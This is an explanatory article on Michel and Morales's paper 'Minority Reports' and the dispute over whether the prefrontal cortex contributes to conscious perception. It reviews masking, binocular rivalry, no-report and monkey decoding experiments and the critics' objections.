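# Matthias Michel and Jorge Morales on the Prefrontal Cortex and Consciousness

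## The dispute over the prefrontal cortex before 2019

Neuroscientists associate the prefrontal cortex (PFC), the front part of the frontal lobe, with planning, decision and working memory, the brief holding of information for use. They disagree about whether it also helps to make perception conscious. Matthias Michel, a philosopher then at the Sorbonne, and Jorge Morales, then at Johns Hopkins University, entered that dispute with *Minority reports*, published in *Mind & Language* online in 2019 and in print in 2020. They defend theories that give the PFC a part in conscious perception against the charge that activity there reflects only reporting an experience and the thinking that a report requires. They leave aside a separate charge, based on patients with damaged frontal lobes, because other researchers had recently answered it. They also leave aside how the PFC would help make perception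 conscious.

Michel and Morales divide the PFC into five regions, all of which receive information from the senses. They admit that they discuss it as a whole because nobody knows which parts matter. Much of the evidence comes from macaque monkeys, whose PFC resembles the human one in its tissue and connections but lacks some human features. For instance, the outer part of the human frontal pole has a pattern of connections not found in macaques.

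### Neural correlates and how to look for them

A neural correlate of consciousness (NCC) is neural activity minimally sufficient for a mental state to be conscious. The activity of a whole brain is presumably sufficient for seeing a rose, but Morales and Lau (2020), in *The Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, point out that saying so is uninformative. The word "minimally" excludes whatever the experience does not need. Michel (2017), in *Methodological Artefacts in Consciousness Science*, used the example of a rose to distinguish NCCs from the prerequisites and consequences of an experience. Activity on the retina is a prerequisite of seeing the flower, but it does not make the difference between seeing it consciously and processing it unconsciously. Thinking of the flower's scent is a consequence of seeing it. Neither is an NCC, though both may accompany the experience every time.

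The definition does not make an NCC necessary for consciousness. Brains often have backups, so two different mechanisms might each be enough for the same experience. Michel and Morales therefore ask whether the PFC is *an* NCC rather than *the* NCC.

To find an NCC, researchers mostly rely on contrastive analysis, a method that the psychologist Bernard Baars described in 1988. Experimenters choose a stimulus that people can process either consciously or unconsciously. They arrange for people to see it on some trials and miss it on others, record their brain activity, and find out whether they saw it on each trial, usually by asking them. Then they compare brain activity on the seen and unseen trials. If nothing else differed between those trials, the difference in brain activity can be attributed to consciousness. Almost every argument in this dispute is about whether something else did differ.

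An early and influential case is the masked-word experiment of Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2001), in *Cerebral mechanisms of word masking and unconscious repetition priming*. A word flashed alone for 29 milliseconds is readable, but it becomes invisible when other shapes, called masks, come immediately before and after it. The experimenters showed four-letter French nouns in a stream of masks and blank screens. People could read the words surrounded by blanks but almost never noticed those surrounded by masks. In separate tests, they detected about 90% of the visible words and 0.7% of the masked ones. When told that a masked word was there and asked to pick it from two choices, they were right 52.9% of the time, which did not differ reliably from guessing.

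Fifteen people did the task in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. Twelve others wore scalp electrodes, which record electrical activity with much finer timing. Since the two streams looked different even apart from the words, the experimenters also ran each stream without the word and subtracted that recording to isolate the response to the word.

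Masked words produced only a weak response in visual areas at the back of the brain. It was about 19% of the response to visible words in one early region, and under 9% in the left fusiform gyrus, a region on the underside of the brain involved in reading. The experimenters detected no response to masked words in the PFC or the parietal cortex, whereas visible words produced clear activity in both. Similarly, the electrodes recorded a broad late wave, peaking at 476 milliseconds, only after visible words.

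In a second experiment, people classified a visible word faster if the same word had just appeared masked, even when one was in capitals and the other in lower case. Their brains had therefore identified a word they had not seen. This means the experimenters were comparing conscious with unconscious reading, rather than reading with no reading at all.

Participants in the scanner had to name each word silently. On visible trials they experienced a word and also had a word to name, while on masked trials they had neither, so the extra PFC activity could reflect the experience or the naming. Michel and Morales use the study to illustrate this flaw, although they describe the participants as reporting the words they noticed, which people did aloud only in the separate tests. This inaccuracy matters little, because silent naming confounds the comparison as much as speaking would. Dehaene and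 colleagues had themselves written that part of the activation probably reflected the covert naming, and they called the wider evidence for a frontal contribution "still inconclusive".

The finding held up well. Michel later reported that researchers had tried contrastive analysis with nearly all of the roughly two dozen ways of making a stimulus invisible, and that most of the results showed more PFC activity when people saw the stimulus. Few people in this debate deny the correlation, but there is disagreement about its cause.

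### What the theories claim

Two families of theory give the PFC a role. One is global workspace theory, which Baars proposed and Dehaene and others turned into a claim about the brain. It holds that a content is conscious when it is made available to many cognitive systems at once, such as those for speech, memory and decision. On this theory, a network of long-range neurons in the prefrontal and parietal cortex broadcasts the content to these systems. Defenders of the theory expect an abrupt, all-or-none surge of activity around 300 milliseconds after a stimulus. For a long time they took an electrical wave called the P3b, part of the late response in Dehaene's experiment, as the signature of this surge.

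Higher-order theorists hold that a mental state is conscious only if the subject represents being in that state. Visual areas may represent a red apple in full detail, but the person does not consciously see the apple until some further process marks or represents that visual state. Morales and Lau place this process mainly in the PFC. They expect the prefrontal activity to be subtle, since it may need only to select or tag activity in visual areas. They therefore make the distinctive prediction that interfering with the relevant prefrontal activity should change what people experience but leave them about as good as before at telling stimuli apart. The visual areas that guide their answers would still be working.

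Posterior theorists place the neural basis of consciousness in the back of the cortex. In *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness*, published in 2006, Lamme argued for what is now known as local recurrence theory. When an image reaches the eye, signals pass forward through the visual areas at about 10 milliseconds a stage and reach the whole brain, including motor areas, within 100 to 150 milliseconds. Lamme holds that this first sweep, however sophisticated, doesn't make anyone conscious of anything. In his view, experience begins when later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones and the two interact. If this interaction then spreads to frontal and parietal areas, the person can report the experience they were already having.

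Lamme's evidence shows how hard this is to test. In one experiment, people watched for white vowels in a stream of letters while squares made of texture appeared around it. Half of them said afterwards that they had seen no squares, but recordings showed that the squares had triggered recurrent processing in their visual areas. A prefrontal theorist can conclude that recurrent processing is not enough for consciousness. Lamme thinks it at least as likely that these people saw the squares but failed to attend to them or remember them. Their answers can't be used to decide between these interpretations, because the two sides disagree about whether such answers are a good guide to experience.

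Supporters of integrated information theory, which is associated with the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, also look to the back of the brain, but for a different reason. They identify an experience with a structure of causes and effects within a physical system, which exists for that system whether or not anything gets passed on. They expect to find this structure mainly in a posterior "hot zone" of the cortex. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theory* (2023) lists this location as an auxiliary prediction of the theory. Evidence of a prefrontal NCC would therefore count against the anatomical claim more directly than against the theory's central idea.

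Writers on the subject often call the posterior theories "first-order", meaning that they do not require representing one's own mental states. The label is imprecise because global workspace theory does not require this either. Sending a content to many systems is different from representing oneself as having it. Global workspace theorists therefore agree with Lamme that consciousness does not require such representation, although they side with higher-order theorists about the PFC. A result in favor of the PFC would not by itself favor higher-order theory.

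### Copying or recruiting

Prefrontal theorists also disagree about what happens to the visual representation. Michel drew this distinction explicitly in his 2022 review, *Conscious Perception and the Prefrontal Cortex*, but he had already used some of the vocabulary in comments on The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Michel and Morales, "Minority Reports"*.

Suppose a group of neurons in the visual cortex represents an apple that someone perceives unconsciously, and the person then becomes conscious of it. On a re-representational theory, the PFC forms a second representation, which makes up the experience. The visual representation may cause the experience but never becomes part of it. On a relational theory, the original representation becomes part of the conscious state because of what prefrontal mechanisms do with it, so no copy is needed. Michel borrows a comparison with joining the army,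 where a recruit takes on a new role but remains the same person.

The two versions have different implications for decoding, the use of a trained classifier to read from brain activity what someone was shown or perceived. If the PFC holds a copy of the experience, it must be possible in principle to decode its content from the PFC. A relational theorist need not accept this. Michel compares the PFC on the relational view to a complicated light switch, which shows whether the light is on but not what is in the room.

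The commitments are reversed for interactions between the PFC and visual areas, such as feedback signals or synchronized firing. A relational theorist has to say that some interaction of this kind is part of what the experience consists in, while a re-representational theorist can treat all of them as incidental.

A failure to decode conscious content from the PFC would therefore weaken only re-representational theories, and only if the method was good enough. The method matters because single prefrontal neurons respond to mixtures of features and tasks, and Morales and Lau warn that simple comparisons of overall fMRI activity can easily miss the information these neurons carry. Evidence that no exchange between the PFC and visual areas forms part of an experience would refute relational theories but not re-representational ones. Proof that visual areas can sustain experience without any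 contribution from the PFC would refute both.

Well-known theories do not always fit clearly on one side. Baars drew on computer systems in which separate programs post information on a shared blackboard, which suggests copying. More recent workspace theorists describe a router that makes content held elsewhere available, which suggests recruitment. Higher-order theories also come in both forms.

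### Two objections, and a change of mind

By 2017 critics of prefrontal theories had two standing arguments. One was that people with extensive damage to the prefrontal cortex (PFC) remain conscious, so the PFC cannot be needed for consciousness. In "Are the Neural Correlates of Consciousness in the Front or in the Back ...?", Boly, Massimini and colleagues (2017) combined this lesion argument with evidence from brain stimulation and imaging to argue broadly for the back of the cortex. *The Journal of Neuroscience* printed their article alongside an opposing one by Brian Odegaard, Robert Knight and Hakwan Lau, "Should a Few Null Findings Falsify Prefrontal Theories of Conscious Perception?" Michel and Morales refer readers to this reply when they set lesions aside.

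The argument from report generalizes the flaw in the masked-word experiment. To report an experience, a person has to remember what they saw, judge it and prepare a response. When the stimulus is barely visible, they must also assess how clearly it appeared, which requires metacognition, the monitoring of one's own mental states. All of these processes draw on the PFC, so we should expect prefrontal activity on seen trials even if the PFC contributes nothing to the seeing. Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Melanie Wilke, Stefan Frässle and Lamme made this argument in 2015 and proposed that researchers stop asking for reports, infer what people see in some other way, and look again at how brain activity differs between seen and unseen trials.

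This simple form of the argument works well against Dehaene's experiment. It is much weaker against studies in which people must answer on every trial, whether or not they saw the stimulus. To challenge those studies, the argument's defenders needed the more developed version that Michel and Morales mainly attack.

Michel had sided with the critics. His 2017 article, subtitled "The Case Against the Global Workspace Theory", starts from the fact that experimenters learn about an experience only after the subject has detected it by introspection. Any neural activity that introspection requires will therefore accompany every reported experience and look like an NCC, whether or not the experience itself requires it. Michel called such activity a methodological artefact. He thought this problem was broader than the usual worry about reports, because people may introspect even when nobody has asked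 them anything.

Higher-order theorists could argue that the activity behind introspection is the real correlate of consciousness after all, since they hold that a state becomes conscious because the subject represents it. Michel replied that David Rosenthal, the leading higher-order theorist, distinguishes introspection from ordinary conscious seeing. For Rosenthal, introspection means deliberately attending to one's own mental states, which ordinary conscious seeing does not require.

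Michel acknowledged that the argument shows only that prefrontal activity *could* be an artefact. To argue that it was one, he cited studies linking the PFC to introspection, experiments in which prefrontal activity seemed to vanish once subjects stopped reporting, and the lesion cases.

In "Minority Reports", which *Mind & Language* received in August 2018, Michel argued against the conclusion of his 2017 article. In his 2022 review he describes the objection from report as "a view that I used to hold". Some of the reasons for the change were already in the 2017 article. He had noted that fMRI and scalp recordings are coarse, that finer instruments might reveal frontal activity independent of introspection, and that some prefrontal areas had stayed active in the best-known experiment without reports. At the time he thought these points too weak to overturn his conclusion.

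## What "Minority Reports" argued

Michel and Morales begin with the simple argument from report, which attributes the extra activity in the PFC to the act of answering. In the great majority of experiments, people have to answer on every trial, so any activity caused by answering would occur on both seen and unseen trials and cancel out when researchers compared them. Since PFC activity still differs between the two, they argue that reporting alone cannot explain the difference.

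Pitts, Metzler and Hillyard (2014), in *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception*, had already developed the argument from report to meet this point. They accepted that a person who answers "I saw nothing" still has to choose and report an answer, but argued that a person who saw a square must also hold it in working memory and consult that memory to choose. On this version, the extra PFC activity comes from storing and using details of the stimulus. Michel and Morales suggest that "argument from report, working memory, and decision-making" would be a more accurate name.

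Pitts and colleagues had evidence that a task adds brain activity of its own. They showed people shapes and colored lines for either 16 milliseconds, too short to see them, or 300 milliseconds, long enough to see them nearly every time. A mask always followed. The task concerned the shapes in some blocks of trials and the colors in others. Visible stimuli that were irrelevant to the task produced an electrical wave over the back of the head at about 200 to 240 milliseconds. The later P3b wave appeared only when the visible stimuli were relevant. This is good evidence against treating the P3b as a signature of consciousness, but weaker evidence about the PFC. Michel later pointed out that researchers more often trace the P3b to the parietal cortex, or to its border with the temporal lobe, than to the PFC.

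Michel and Morales derive two predictions from the developed argument. The first is that people use a particular set of mental capacities when they report seeing something, but not when they report seeing nothing. The second is that the PFC responds about equally to seen and unseen stimuli when people don't have to report what they see. They argue that both are false.

If Michel and Morales are right, an objection to prefrontal theories fails. But this would not show that the PFC helps to make perception conscious, because attention or confidence might also raise its activity on seen trials. In their abstract, they claim only that prefrontal theories survive the objection, but in their conclusion they write that there is already "solid evidence" of the PFC's involvement in consciousness. Several of their experiments support the first claim much better than the second.

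### What people store when they answer

Their first reply to Pitts and colleagues is that the brain also retains details of stimuli that people do not see. The main evidence comes from Salti, Monto and colleagues (2015), *Distinct cortical codes and temporal dynamics for conscious and unconscious percepts*. Twelve people looked for a short tilted line that flashed at one of eight locations just before a mask. On each trial they chose a location, guessing if necessary, and then said whether they thought their choice was right and whether they had seen the line. The experimenters recorded the electrical and magnetic fields that the participants' brains produced.

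People saw about 62% of the lines. Michel and Morales reverse this, writing that the mask hid roughly 60%. When people had seen nothing, they still chose the correct location 50.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Classifiers could decode the location from the recordings for up to 800 milliseconds, whether or not people had seen the line. Michel and Morales stress that the dorsolateral PFC, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe, carried information about the locations of unseen lines. People therefore retained and used a detail, the line's location, on unseen trials too. Even so, brain activity on seen and unseen trials began to differ after about 270 milliseconds.

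This refutes the claim that people have nothing to store on unseen trials, but the results suggest that they store less than on seen trials. On trials with correct answers, the classifier gave the true location an average probability of 0.162 when people had seen the line and 0.155 when they had not, against a chance level of 0.125. Classifiers trained on unseen trials worked equally well on seen ones, while those trained on seen trials did worse on unseen ones. Salti and colleagues concluded that brain activity on seen trials contained additional information about location, which they traced to upper parietal and frontal areas. A critic could say that this additional information is the heavier memory load that Pitts and colleagues had in mind.

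The experiment also may not have measured memory. When people answered correctly, they took an average of 701 milliseconds to choose a location they had seen and 878 milliseconds to choose one they had not, so they spent much of the 800-millisecond window making the choice. Michel and Morales cite better evidence of storage from other experiments, in which information about unseen stimuli lasted for several seconds.

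Salti and colleagues also concluded that their results rule out theories on which conscious and unconscious perception use identical codes and differ only in a metacognitive tag. This is awkward for some prefrontal theorists, because some higher-order theorists hold a view much like the one Salti and colleagues rejected.

### Experiments that need only a yes or no

Michel and Morales's second reply is that many tasks do not require people to store details of the stimulus. They distinguish identification tasks, in which people report what or where a stimulus was, from detection tasks, in which people report only whether it was there. In a detection task, a person can store the decision "yes" or "no" without remembering the stimulus's shape or color. If so, seen and unseen trials place the same demand on memory.

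Michel and Morales suggest that the same may be true of identification, since a person could store a decision instead of an image. This is less convincing, because the decision "it was a square" still contains a detail of the stimulus, and a person who has seen no shape has nothing equivalent to store.

Michel and Morales's main example of detection is a 2018 experiment by van Vugt and colleagues. Monkeys watched for a very faint stimulus that appeared for 50 milliseconds, always in the same place. 450 milliseconds later, they moved their eyes to that place if they had detected it, or to a separate dot if they had not. Activity in the dorsolateral PFC followed the monkeys' answers, rising when they detected the stimulus but not when they missed it. Activity in two visual areas, V1 and V4, instead followed what was on the screen. In his 2022 review, Michel adds that these areas remained highly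 active on missed trials and responded almost identically to false alarms, when the monkeys reported a stimulus that wasn't there, and correct rejections, when they correctly reported none.

However, the monkeys knew throughout the delay which eye movement each answer required, so they prepared to look at one place when they saw the stimulus and at another when they missed it. Part of the difference in the PFC could reflect this preparation.

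Merten and Nieder (2012) avoided this problem by not telling monkeys how to answer until after the delay. They showed a stimulus of varying intensity for 100 milliseconds and recorded from neurons in the lateral PFC. During the delay, some neurons were active when the monkey had decided "yes" and others when it had decided "no", so the PFC stored either decision. While the stimulus was on, only the "yes" neurons responded. Michel and Morales argue that if these neurons only stored a decision for later report, they would have been active only during the delay. They add that some neurons tracked the intensity of seen stimuli, even though the monkeys never had to report intensity.

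The result counts against a pure storage account, but it also shows that "yes" activity began with the stimulus and "no" activity came later. Deciding that something is present may therefore engage the PFC sooner than deciding that nothing is, and this alone could produce more activity on seen trials. Michel and Morales say that their opponents must explain why such similar reports would use fundamentally different brain areas, but their opponents need only the much weaker claim that the same area works at different times or to different degrees. Merten and Nieder themselves wrote only that the early responses "might reflect the subjective experience of the stimulus".

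De Lafuente and Romo (2005) ran a similar test with touch. Monkeys pressed one button if they felt a stimulus and another if they did not. Activity in the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, followed the physical strength of the stimulus, while later activity in the frontal lobe followed the monkey's answer. In a control task, the correct button lit up at the start of each trial, so the monkey knew which one to press before anything touched it. The frontal neurons' activity was nearly identical in both tasks. If these neurons represented the choice of button, they would have fired in the control task when the button lit up.

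This is strong evidence that the neurons were not encoding a planned button press. Michel and Morales conclude that the neurons represented the perceptual decision that a stimulus was present or absent. But a decision about a stimulus is not necessarily an experience of it, so a posterior theorist can say that the experience occurred earlier, in the back of the brain.

The recordings also came from the pre-supplementary motor area, at the edge of the PFC. Michel and Morales include this area in the PFC in their section on anatomy, along with the frontal eye fields, which help control where the eyes look. Many anatomists class both with the motor or premotor areas of the frontal lobe. When Michel and Morales describe this experiment, they say it is relevant because the pre-supplementary motor area is densely connected to the PFC. A reader who draws the PFC's boundary further forward would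 count the result as evidence about a neighboring region.

All three experiments used monkeys, which cannot describe what they experience. A monkey that answers "no" may have seen nothing, or something too faint to risk a "yes". The experiments separate detection from remembering details and from planning movements more cleanly than most human studies do, but they do not separate detection from experience.

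### Matching performance

The third reply concerns experiments in which people rate how visible a stimulus was. Any stimulus can be visible or invisible, so someone can remember a visibility rating without remembering what the stimulus looked like. Lau and Passingham (2006) asked people whether a masked shape was a square or a diamond, and then whether they had seen it. They compared two conditions in which people were equally accurate about the shape but differed in how often they reported seeing it. Activity in the middle of the dorsolateral PFC was higher in the condition where people reported seeing the shape more often.

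People usually do better at a task when they see the stimulus, so most comparisons of seen and unseen trials also compare good performance with poor performance. This experiment is valuable because people had to remember the shape in both conditions and did so equally well. The difference in the PFC is therefore hard to attribute to memory for the shape.

The difference could still have come from the rating, since metacognition may take more work, or lead to more confidence, when there is an appearance to judge. Michel and Morales answer that a difference in introspection during an experience is not *post-perceptual*, since it does not come after perception. They also think people put equal introspective effort into both answers, although they cite no measurement of this. Their point about timing counts against the claim that the difference lies in post-perceptual processing, but it doesn't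 show whether the PFC contributes to the experience or monitors it as it happens.

The experiment also does not show that visual areas make no difference. Michel warns in his review that fMRI is fairly insensitive and can miss differences in those areas.

### The prefrontal cortex without reports

Much of the evidence on the second prediction comes from binocular rivalry. When experimenters show a different image to each eye, people see one image for a few seconds and then the other, although neither image changes. Frässle and colleagues (2014) showed gratings drifting in opposite directions. When people perceive motion like this, their eyes slowly follow it and then jump back, so the experimenters could infer what each person was seeing from eye movements, along with changes in pupil size.

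Frässle and colleagues compared rivalry with a "replay", in which they physically switched the images so that people saw similar changes. People either reported the changes or simply watched. According to *The exclusionary approach to consciousness* (2023), the difference between rivalry and replay in frontal areas almost disappeared when people only watched. Frässle and colleagues concluded that frontal activity was associated with reporting and introspection rather than with rivalry itself.

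Michel and Morales respond that some frontal activity remained. They rely on *Introspection, attention or awareness?* (2014), in which Zaretskaya and Narinyan noted that activity in the right inferior and superior frontal areas did not fall significantly. Zaretskaya and Narinyan also suspected that people paid less attention when they had nothing to report, because activity had fallen in many places outside the frontal lobe and, in the pupil-based analysis, each image stayed in view for longer, as happens when people attend less to rivalry.

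Marnix Naber, who had worked on the original experiment, partly agreed. In *Is the Frontal Lobe Involved in Conscious Perception?*, Naber and Brascamp (2015) called the experiment's conclusion "a bit audacious" and accepted that the two right frontal areas had stayed active. They distinguished activity that reflects what someone is seeing from activity that makes the image switch. They held that the experiment was about switches, and that the PFC could represent what people see without causing the switches.

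Michel and Morales go further and argue that switching may have nothing to do with consciousness, since Zou and colleagues (2016) found that two invisible gratings can also compete. They think the important question is whether the PFC takes part in consciousness of the switch and of the image that follows. As evidence that it does, they cite an experiment by Brascamp and colleagues in which PFC activity did not rise when people failed to notice a switch.

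The neuroscientist Richard Passingham, whom Michel quotes in his review, later offered a better explanation of Frässle's result. People consciously see changing images during both rivalry and replay. If the PFC contributes to this experience, it should be active in both, so subtracting one from the other would remove the activity of interest. Passingham recommended comparing each condition with a baseline instead.

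This explanation protects prefrontal theories from Frässle's result, but it also weakens Michel and Morales's appeal to the activity that remained. If people have similar experiences during rivalry and replay, any extra activity during rivalry probably reflects something other than having the experience, such as resolving the conflict between the two images. In that case, the comparison is a poor test of prefrontal theories whatever the result.

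Lumer and Rees (1999) avoided reports in another way. People watched rivaling images freely and confirmed only afterward that they had seen them alternate. Activity in the lateral PFC, especially its lower part, rose and fell together with activity in visual areas beyond V1, the first visual area of the cortex, but not with activity in V1. The link was stronger during rivalry than when both eyes received compatible images and people saw a stable picture. The result shows that communication between the PFC and visual areas does not depend on pressing a button. However, people could notice and think about the alternation without reporting it, and correlated activity does not show which area influences the other.

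The most direct evidence comes from Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2012), who recorded from single neurons in the lateral PFC of monkeys. They used binocular flash suppression, in which an image flashed to one eye reliably hides an image already in front of the other. This let them infer what a monkey saw without asking it to respond. Neurons fired more when their preferred image was visible than when it was hidden, even though the hidden image was still in front of one eye. This is the kind of finding that re-representational theorists need, because the neurons distinguished between one visible image and another rather than just becoming more active on seen trials.

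In *Is the frontal lobe involved in conscious perception?* (2014), Safavi, Kapoor and colleagues, including Panagiotaropoulos, used the recordings to challenge Frässle's conclusion. They accepted that the PFC might only be reading out information from the temporal cortex, or monitoring it in some way unrelated to movement. The recordings refute the claim that PFC activity follows perception only when an animal must report, but they don't show whether the animal's experience depends on that activity.

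### What fMRI can miss

Tse and colleagues (2005) made simple shapes invisible by showing masks immediately before and after them, or left them visible by adding a short delay. People in the scanner did not report what they saw, because the experimenters already knew which shapes were visible from five people's earlier ratings. Only visual areas, and not the PFC, were more active when the shapes were visible.

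Michel and Morales argue that the PFC probably did respond and that fMRI missed it. A test that finds no significant difference does not show that there is none, and small studies often miss real effects. They argue that this problem is especially serious for the PFC. The standard analysis compares the overall level of activity in a region, which works well for large effects, but they expect the prefrontal difference between conscious and unconscious perception to be small.

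The other reason is that prefrontal neurons respond in mixed ways, which Morales and Lau also stress. When a person becomes conscious of a stimulus, some neurons may fire more and their neighbors less. Each point in an fMRI image averages over many neurons, so the average activity may hardly change even though the pattern does. Michel and Morales therefore recommend analyzing patterns across many points and recording directly from the brain.

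Michel and Morales cite two studies that used electrodes on the surface of the brain. In one, Noy and colleagues (2015) detected activity related to conscious perception in frontal and parietal areas when people did not report. This activity was less than a third as strong as the activity in visual areas, which fits the idea that fMRI could miss it. But this figure combines frontal and parietal electrodes, so it doesn't measure the PFC alone.

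Vidal and colleagues (2015) used a dark gray, fuzzy circle that vanished when they suddenly reduced its contrast. In an earlier test, halving the contrast had made it disappear 95% of the time. They then recorded brain activity without asking participants for reports, and compared the circle's disappearance with its return to view, using identical stimuli for both. The main differences included activity in the inferior frontal gyrus, which is part of the PFC, and in the anterior insula, which is not. Posterior theorists usually leave the insula out of their "hot zone" too, so they would expect neither finding.

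These studies make it more plausible that Tse and colleagues missed a real signal. They do not establish it, because they used different stimuli and different people, and Michel and Morales do not calculate how small a signal the earlier experiment could have detected. Critics have also questioned how far low sensitivity can explain away null results. Recording with electrodes also does not rule out private judgment as a source of the signal. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (2026) points out that studies of this kind try to separate experience from outward reports, but not from metacognitive judgments that people keep to themselves.

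Appealing to weak signals creates a problem for prefrontal theorists. fMRI easily detected prefrontal activity in many experiments with reports. If the activity becomes hard to detect when reports stop, much of the original activity probably did come from the task. Michel and Morales accept that the PFC is probably involved in both reporting and consciousness. In his review, Michel adds that the activity associated with consciousness may be subtler than global workspace theorists assumed. This is less of a problem for higher-order theorists, who did not expect a large surge.

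### Dreams

Dreaming is a natural case of experience without a task, and Boly and colleagues had used it to argue against prefrontal theories. They cited sleep studies that linked dreaming to the back of the cortex. In one of these, Siclari and colleagues (2017) could use posterior but not anterior activity to predict whether a dream contained things such as faces or speech.

Michel and Morales reply that prefrontal theorists already accept that posterior areas carry the contents of experience, so predicting a dream's content from those areas does not show that they make it conscious. This reply works better for relational theorists than for re-representational ones, who must say that a limitation of the method explains the failure to predict dream contents from the prefrontal cortex.

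Michel and Morales also cite a 2018 review by Fazekas and Nemeth, who collected many studies that found increased PFC activity during dreams. The increases were mostly in the medial PFC, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, but some were in the dorsolateral PFC. The studies used methods ranging from blood-flow imaging to electrodes inside the brain. Michel and Morales conclude only that these studies undermine the idea that the PFC shuts down during dreams. To link the activity to dreaming itself, researchers would have to compare sleep with and without dreams in the same sleep stage, as in the studies that Boly and colleagues cited.

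Researchers usually learn about dreams by waking people and asking them, so even this evidence depends on reports. Michel and Morales think every no-report experiment does too, because researchers can treat an eye movement or a type of stimulus as a sign of experience only after matching it with what people say. They still recommend that prefrontal theorists use such experiments to reduce confounds and find out which prefrontal mechanisms matter.

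## Objections from critics and later experiments without reports

The Brains Blog held its symposium on "Minority Reports" before the paper appeared in print. Michael Pitts and Kevin Ortego, both of Reed College, wrote one of the commentaries. Michel and Morales had criticized Pitts's version of the argument from report. Pitts and Ortego took the paper to mean that experiments with reports were already well controlled and that experiments without them were unnecessary, and they agreed to comment largely because they thought this would send the wrong message to young researchers. Michel and Morales replied that this was a misreading, but some disagreements remained.

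### Memory, confounds and null results

Michel and Morales argued that a person in a detection task needs to store only a decision, such as "seen". Pitts and Ortego answered that people remember more than the task requires. They said that if an experimenter stopped the task and unexpectedly asked about the stimulus's color, shape or location, people could almost always answer. This "incidental memory", even when the task doesn't use it, might explain the extra activity on seen trials.

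Michel replied in his 2022 review that removing reports does not remove incidental memory, so experiments without reports have the same problem. He would also doubt that someone had seen a stimulus if they could not answer a single question about it. Both points are convincing. He adds that the brain can hold items in memory without sustained activity, so incidental memory might barely affect the recordings. This point is weaker, because forming a memory may require activity even if keeping it does not.

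Michel and Morales also wanted their opponents to specify which mental process was the confound. Storing a stimulus, categorizing it and silently naming it are different processes, and each might need its own control. Pitts and Ortego thought that sorting them out could take years and was unnecessary. If a brain signal disappears when people have no task, although they still see the stimulus on some trials and miss it on others, researchers can rule it out as a correlate of consciousness without knowing what it did. In their view, researchers who use reports should have to control for these processes, since any experiment that asks for an answer on every trial will probably involve at least one of the processes.

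This shortcut works only if removing the task leaves the experience unchanged. Duman, Ehmann and colleagues (2022) doubt that it does in *The No-Report Paradigm*, arguing that people with little to do alternate between watching the display and daydreaming, so a signal may vanish because they have disengaged from the stimulus. Michel recommends also running experiments that keep the task and match the confounding processes across conditions, as Lau and Passingham did with performance.

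The sharpest disagreement was about null results. Michel and Morales had compared failing to detect prefrontal activity to failing to see Saturn through a telescope that is too small. Pitts and Ortego replied that their own method was clearly sensitive enough, because it detects the visual awareness negativity, a wave that typically measures 1 to 2 microvolts and stays the same with or without reports. The method therefore could not have missed the P3b wave, which often measures 8 to 16 microvolts with reports and disappears completely without them.

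Michel accepts that the P3b is probably not a correlate of conscious perception, but a small prefrontal signal could remain after a large task-related one disappears. Pitts and Ortego left open whether fMRI studies would show a similar pattern, in which strong prefrontal activity disappears but weaker activity elsewhere remains.

In a 2021 study, Sergent and colleagues recorded scalp activity while people listened to vowels hidden in noise and either reported them or did something else. According to Michel, the large late wave in the reporting condition combined two overlapping signals. One reflected the decision and disappeared when people didn't have to report the vowels, while the other remained. The experimenters traced some of the remaining activity to the PFC, although scalp recordings give only a rough location.

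By the end of the exchange, Pitts and Ortego agreed with Michel and Morales that removing button presses is not enough, because experiments must also eliminate the thinking that follows perception. They also agreed that no experiment without reports had refuted prefrontal theories, and that some recent reviews may have overstated the case against them. Both pairs favored using several kinds of no-report experiment, since each kind may leave some confounds.

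### The bored monkey problem

The philosopher Ned Block, in *What Is Wrong with the No-Report Paradigm and How to Fix It* (2019), argued that removing reports leaves serious confounds. He was responding to early results from monkeys that spent hours watching gratings drift up and down, with no task except to keep their eyes on the display. A monkey might think about whichever direction of motion it sees, and electrodes in the PFC could then pick up the thought instead of the experience. Random daydreams would not cause this problem, because they would not match what the monkey was seeing.

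Kapoor, Dwarakanath and colleagues published the full experiment in 2022 as *Decoding internally generated transitions of conscious contents in the prefrontal cortex*. They placed a grid of 96 electrodes in the lower lateral PFC of each of two macaques. The monkeys experienced binocular rivalry between upward and downward motion, and the experimenters inferred each switch from the monkeys' eye movements, as Frässle and colleagues had done. In comparison trials, they physically alternated the two images.

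They recorded 987 units, each a single neuron or a few neurons whose signals they could not separate. Among units that preferred one direction when there was no rivalry, 76% fired more on average when the monkey saw that direction after a spontaneous switch. The difference was statistically reliable in 40% of them. Only 4% reliably fired more when their preferred direction was hidden from perception.

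A classifier could decode from this activity which direction the monkey saw, with up to 95% accuracy when the experimenters pooled all the recordings. Within single sessions, accuracy after spontaneous switches averaged 86%. Classifiers trained on activity recorded while the images physically alternated also worked during rivalry. This transfer would have failed if the PFC had registered both images whether or not the monkey perceived them.

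The eye movements could have produced the signal, so Kapoor and colleagues also had the monkeys hold their gaze on a fixed spot while a single pattern moved. Classifiers trained when the monkeys' eyes moved freely could identify the pattern's direction when their gaze was fixed, and vice versa. The signal is also unlikely to reflect a suppressed report, because the monkeys had never learned to report or classify motion.

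These controls do not rule out thoughts about the motion. In *Prefrontal Cortex and Consciousness* (2020), Panagiotaropoulos, Dwarakanath and Kapoor replied to Block that such thoughts would have to recur reliably and match the stimulus trial after trial. They saw no reason for bored monkeys to have such consistent thoughts, especially when no action depended on the direction of motion. Michel adds that general thoughts such as "there's the change again" would not help Block's objection, because a classifier could not use them to identify the direction.

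The reply works against the suggestion that the monkeys were deliberately musing. In *What does decoding from the PFC reveal about consciousness?* (2024), Block answers that they might categorize the motion automatically, which would be reliable and specific without effort. Michel had already suggested a similar possibility, that the PFC automatically computes confidence in whatever the animal perceives.

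Block's evidence comes from the same vowel experiment. In some sessions without vowel reports, the experimenters occasionally asked people what was on their minds. People tended to answer "the sound" when the vowel had triggered widespread brain activity, including some in the PFC. The experimenters took this activity as a sign that people were aware of the vowel. Block points out that the answer is more direct evidence that they were thinking about it.

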